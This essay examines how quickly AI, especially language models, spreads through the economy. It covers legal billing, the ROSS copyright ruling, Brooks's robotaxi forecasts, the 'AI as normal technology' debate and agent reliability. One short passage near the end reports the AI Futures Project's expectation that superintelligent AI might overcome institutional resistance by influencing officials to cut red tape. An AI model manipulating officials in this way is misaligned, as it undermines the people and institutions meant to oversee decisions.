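### Has hourly billing kept lawyers from saving time?

Suppose a law firm charges $400 an hour and takes ten hours to review a contract. If a language model cuts this to six hours, the bill falls from $4,000 to $2,400. The firm can't bill for the four hours saved, because Formal Opinion 512 tells lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for the time they actually spend. The firm gains only if it finds other work for those hours. With a fixed fee of $4,000, it would keep the whole benefit.

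However, hourly billing has not kept law firms from adopting AI. Bloomberg Law found that competition was their main reason for adopting it, and a firm may rather lose four billable hours than lose the client. This fits Remus and Levy's expectation that the pace of adoption would depend on pressure from clients. They also thought companies' own legal departments would value efficiency more than law firms do, and lawyers in those departments do use AI more often. But those lawyers may also handle more routine contracts, which would suit AI regardless of how anyone paid for the work.

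Billing records may understate the effect. Legal research is among the most common uses of AI in Law360's survey, yet it made up only 0.5% of the hours on the invoices Remus and Levy studied. One person they interviewed said clients dislike paying for research, so lawyers may record the time as legal analysis or not bill it at all. If AI mostly saves time clients never paid for, a lawyer could work faster without the client's bill changing.

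Hourly billing was *bypassed* as a barrier to *use*, but its influence on *economic effect* is *undecided*. Bloomberg Law describes AI as "not an efficiency bombshell", which could mean that hourly billing discourages lawyers from saving time, that checking uses up the time they save, or that the tools don't save much. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing hours, fees and hiring for similar work under hourly and fixed fees. A drop in hiring alone wouldn't be enough, because hiring can fall for other reasons. Remus and Levy attributed the weak market for lawyers when they wrote mainly to an oversupply of lawyers, not to software. They also warned that in a lawsuit, each side might use the time it saves to make more work for the other.

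Hourly billing shouldn't hold back services sold directly to the public, since a chatbot subscription costs the same whether a task takes the user one hour or ten.

### Who controls the legal texts?

One of the new products Remus and Levy mentioned was made by ROSS Intelligence, a company three University of Toronto students had founded after entering an IBM competition. Users could ask ROSS a legal question in ordinary English and get relevant passages from court decisions. Unlike a language model, it did not write its own answers.

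ROSS already had about ten million court decisions, which anyone may copy, but it lacked examples of which passages answered which questions. Editors at Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, write "headnotes", short summaries of each point of law in a decision, and link each one to the passage it came from. Westlaw has millions of these links. Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*.

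ROSS then paid a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's staff turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, and the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote usually became the "great" answer. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that ROSS had infringed copyright by copying 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that ROSS's use was not fair because its purpose was very similar to Westlaw's and ROSS meant to compete with Westlaw directly.

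Critics dispute both parts of the ruling. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when there are very few ways to express an idea. Six developers of rival legal tools had made the same argument before the ruling in *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (Malone and Gebhard-Koenigstein, 2025). They argued that an editor who has to state a point of law briefly and accurately has little choice but to follow the judge's words. They also said that the lawsuit had shut ROSS down and that broad copyright would protect the few companies that dominate legal research. Thomson Reuters replied that ROSS could have trained its system on the court decisions it already had.

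The ruling leaves those decisions free for anyone to use and doesn't decide whether a company may train a language model on copyrighted text. But a newcomer now has to pay lawyers to match questions with passages, or find another way to train its system, while Thomson Reuters can train its own search tools on the headnotes and has done so. Control of legal texts held up as a barrier to companies that want to build research tools from a competitor's editorial work.

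This barrier did not keep lawyers from using AI. They could buy AI tools from the owners of the large legal databases, and both they and the public could ask a general chatbot, so for both groups the barrier was *bypassed*. Lawyers may still pay higher prices because ROSS is gone, but ROSS had advertised prices "in line with" Westlaw's, and nobody knows what it would have charged once it had to compete with language models.

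## Is the spread of language models a fair test of the 2017 arguments?

Judging the old forecasts by the spread of language models may be unfair to the forecasters. They were writing about robots and custom-built prediction systems, and most of them cared about how soon AI would change the economy, not how many people would try it. The comparison may also make their arguments look better than they were. Where firms have been slow to use AI, the AI may not have been good enough, in which case it would be wrong to attribute the delay to deployment friction.

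### What happened to the AI of 2017

The kind of AI that forecasters had in mind still exists, and it did spread slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used decades-old statistical methods. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid AI progress, doesn't dispute this finding but calls it a relic of the 2010s. It argues that language models have since overtaken these systems.

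Besides friction, the spread was slow because some tools worked poorly. One well-known tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms, so a hospital lost little by not buying it.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars were Brooks's own example. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about them, mostly in the form "no earlier than" a given year, and has reviewed them every January since. The predictions looked pessimistic at the time. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also lists 20 forecasts that major executives made in about 2017. Eighteen were for dates up to 2025, and none of those had come true.

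| Event in the United States | Brooks in 2018: no earlier than | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major city that picks up and drops off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo operated in 15 cities |
| Electric cars make up 30% of car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

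Brooks doesn't count the San Francisco service as a miss, because in 2018 "driverless" meant that no human would intervene, and Waymo's cars can call on remote staff. But in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) agreed to count services with remote help towards the 50 cities, and declared that prediction correct 18 months early. By the same looser definition, Brooks's San Francisco prediction was about eight years too pessimistic. "No earlier than" predictions are also fairly safe, since they count as correct if the event never happens.

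The 50-city prediction will probably hold, though by a smaller margin than Brooks expected. Brooks thought Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and could not then expand to 50 within a year. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo was already in 15 US cities by the end of October, with 15 more "up next".

Remote help also seems rarer than Brooks assumed when he wrote that the cars were believed to need it every few miles. Figures from California's regulator, in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026, or one every 206 miles. The count may miss help that staff gave to moving cars.

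Even so, there are still very few robotaxis. Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). That would be less than 0.01% of American cars, using Brooks's 2018 total of about 260 million, though a taxi carries far more people than a private car does. OpenAI, meanwhile, gained roughly 400 million weekly users in the year to September 2026, and hardly any of them had to buy new hardware.

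The expense of self-driving cars fits Brooks's narrow claim about hardware. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in one quarter. Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving vehicles over the coming years, according to Yildirim (2026), in *'They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues'*.

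But hardware probably was not the main cause of the long wait. For most of the time since Dickmanns's motorway drive in 1987, no car could drive itself safely through a city. Once Waymo's cars could, its business grew quickly, and annual rides more than tripled to 15 million in 2025. Different kinds of difficulty remain. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that staff could not keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 after safety incidents.

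Friction can even slow improvements to the technology itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss why a developer of self-driving cars has to test them on real roads. The developer must wait for failures in order to learn from them, and the public may not want to be test subjects. In such a case, it makes little sense to ask whether the product or its environment caused the delay.

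The spread of chatbots therefore doesn't refute Brooks's claim about equipment, but it does count against the broader claim that nearly all innovations in AI take far longer to deploy than people imagine, because language models are AI too. Brooks had partly anticipated chatbots. The 2018 list included a conversational agent that could keep track of long-term context without falling into repetitive patterns, with a laboratory version no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. ChatGPT came slightly before those dates, although its early versions remembered little from one conversation to the next. But Brooks admits having had "no idea" that language models would be the next big thing in AI.

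The change of technology is a weaker defence for the other arguments. Brynjolfsson and colleagues were writing about any general-purpose technology, and McKinsey's list of work activities covered offices as well as factories.

### Four speeds

In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argued that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

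- **Research** usually takes ten to twenty years to get from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration. Neural networks took about sixty to get from the first simple models to language models.
- **Hype** can build within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a year later they were on almost every bus that advertised AI.
- **Deployment at scale** typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
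- **Reshaping the economy** takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. Brooks's examples include domestic electricity and shipping containers.

Brooks accepts that copying software costs nothing, but he attributes the delay in adoption to businesses that wait to see how others fare or don't want to change how they work. For example, Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012.

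The 20-year rule already looks doubtful if it refers to consumers. Brooks describes this stage as the time from a well-engineered product to "mass adoption", and three in five working-age Americans used generative AI less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Linux is also a hard case for adoption, since it had to displace systems that people already used. The rule is more plausible for businesses that have to "re-engineer" themselves around new software. If that is what Brooks meant, the rule implies mass adoption of language models by about 2042.

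When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all the earlier examples. That is a good reason to start from history. But Brooks gives only a handful of examples and doesn't count fast and slow technologies, so 50 years is a rule of thumb rather than a measured limit.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar view in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". As Thompson explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. In a talk based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says he expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

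They divide the process into four stages. Developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A company can now offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that shortens only part of the process. They summarise this as "deployment is not diffusion" in a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their most striking example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released the first of them, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day.

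Some of their other evidence is now out of date. They noted that ChatGPT took about a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, and inferred that growth had slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. OpenAI has since reached 1.2 billion weekly users. They also noted that the share of doctors using AI for help with diagnosis had risen by only one percentage point in a year, to 12%. By early 2026 it was 17%, a faster but still modest rise.

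Hours of use can support both interpretations. The essay cited an estimate that Americans used generative AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024. Two years later, the figure was about 5%, or roughly 1.4 to 10 times the earlier level, depending on where in that range it started. The AI Futures Project doubts that hours matter much, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

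*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is sound, because the effects would start slowly both if AI were like electricity and if they were about to accelerate.

### What would count against each view?

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world in 2035 or 2045. They think human choices could lead to very different futures, and they call their thesis "almost tautological" for people who share their view of how technology affects society. This makes the thesis difficult to test. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves. They also plan to track when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work. Agents that capable would test their claims about outside barriers much more severely. If agents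 could handle insurance claims as well as staff do, for example, and most insurers reorganised around them within two years, those barriers would look weak.

The first and last dates in this table follow from the forecasters' predictions, while the two 2035 dates between them are just reasonable cutoffs.

| Claim | What would count against it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks: no driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Services in 50 of them | End of 2027 |
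| Brooks: software typically takes 20 years or more to scale | Most firms have reorganised their main work around language models | 2035 |
| Brooks, Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will take decades to transform the economy | US labour productivity grows by over 4% a year for five years, led by the industries that use AI most | 2035 |
| AI Futures Project: AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, with a profound jump in ability | No such jump | About 2035 |

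The 4% threshold is well above the 2.8% a year of 1995–2004, and five years is long enough to rule out a rebound from a recession. But slow growth would not confirm the slow view, because weak AI would produce the same figures.

### How to tell friction from a weak product

Suppose that few of an insurer's staff use its language model. The company's rules may be stopping them, or the model may be bad at insurance. To find out, a researcher could compare use before and after a better model arrives while the rules stay the same, or change the rules and keep the model. With enough similar offices, one could do both. The results might look like this:

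| Share of staff using the model | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 20% | 30% |
| Relaxed rules | 40% | 70% |

In this invented example, the better model adds 10 points under the old rules and 30 under the relaxed ones. Relaxing the rules adds 20 points with the old model and 40 with the better one. We therefore can't give a single figure for how much of the low use was due to friction, because a barrier prevents more use as the technology it restricts improves. A rule that had little effect in 2023 could be a serious obstacle by 2026.

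There is little good evidence on the effect of **better models**. ChatGPT Enterprise use jumped across all customers at once in early 2026, which suggests that the product had improved, but nobody held everything else constant. The "thinking" models are a better example, and they suggest that friction mattered. People had to pick such a model from a menu until OpenAI released GPT-5, when ChatGPT began to choose automatically when to reason at length. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of this ability then rose dramatically. But GPT-5 was also a new model, and because ChatGPT made the choice, the rise doesn't show that users wanted the longer reasoning or gained from it.

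Researchers can also compare people whose jobs have similar technical exposure, meaning that language models could help with a similar share of their tasks. In the European survey that Henseke analysed, the link between exposure and use was stronger for graduates and for people whose work involved more abstract thinking. Across the 35 countries, the share of workers using language models ranged from under 3% to about a quarter. Workers in all of these countries could use much the same models, so differences in what the models can do are unlikely to explain most of that gap, although models may work less well in smaller languages. The result for abstract work is harder to interpret, because the exposure ratings may underestimate how useful language models are for it.

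None of this isolates the effect of rules. That would require comparing two occupations with equal exposure but different restrictions. Danish financial advisors and marketing staff come close, and the advisors were much less likely to use ChatGPT. But that gap could also reflect the greater harm caused by a wrong figure in a pension plan than by a poor slogan.

The cleanest method is to remove one barrier for a randomly chosen group. In an experiment that Henseke describes, giving workers access to Microsoft's Copilot cut the time they spent on email but did not change how many tasks they did or which ones, so lack of access was not the only barrier to changing how they worked. Chen and Bao's ten minutes of training raised the share of law students who used a language model, but most still did not use it. To test workflow inertia in the same way, researchers would have to take similar firms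 that all had the same model and get a randomly chosen group of them to reorganise around it, which few managers would agree to do.

### Could AI do the reorganising itself?

The AI Futures Project thinks past delays are a poor guide to how quickly language models will spread, because the models are general and in some ways like people. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay the developer, hire specialists to connect it and train its doctors. The group says a language model is "near-trivial to integrate into various workflows", and that people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. It also expects the pace of adoption to depend on the boldest users rather than the most cautious institutions. It is most interested in AI companies, governments and armed forces, and notes that AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest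 models. It concedes that factories will be harder.

In a stronger version of the argument, AI works like a remote employee. It would log in to a firm's existing software, read the manuals and old emails, ask colleagues about anything unclear, and then write the missing code or redraft the procedures. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, so if AI can supply much of its own complementary investment, the decades that electricity took are weak evidence of how long AI will take.

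Human employees and consultants can already do all of this, yet firms still take years to reorganise. Part of the delay is skilled work that AI could do faster and more cheaply, such as studying an old system and writing software to replace it. The rest comes from getting people to agree on who gives up a department, who signs off the results and who pays for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor mean this second kind of delay when they argue that better technical design can't remove limits outside the AI. They cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

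The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to overcome even this, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. A more ordinary possibility is that established firms never agree, and lose their customers to new firms organised around AI from the start.

Agents made clear progress on the skilled work in 2026. In May, a few dozen of Google's agents built an operating system for $917 in computing fees. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* treats this as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. It adds that the instructions ran to many thousands of lines, and that simple operating systems are a common student project with plenty of public code available. A firm's billing procedures, by contrast, are not public and are often unwritten.

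Long tasks also require high reliability. Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Agents that check their own work do better, but compounding errors help explain why a person stepped in within ten steps for most of the agents practitioners described. Newer models may already need less supervision.

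Robotaxis show that an agent can spread without being perfect. Waymo's cars stop for remote assistance about four times in every 100 rides, and Waymo pays people around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. The service still works because failures are rare enough for a small staff to handle. Similarly, one person in an office could handle the exceptions from dozens of agents. But Waymo built its company around this arrangement, while an insurer would first have to change its staffing, approvals and rules on who is responsible.
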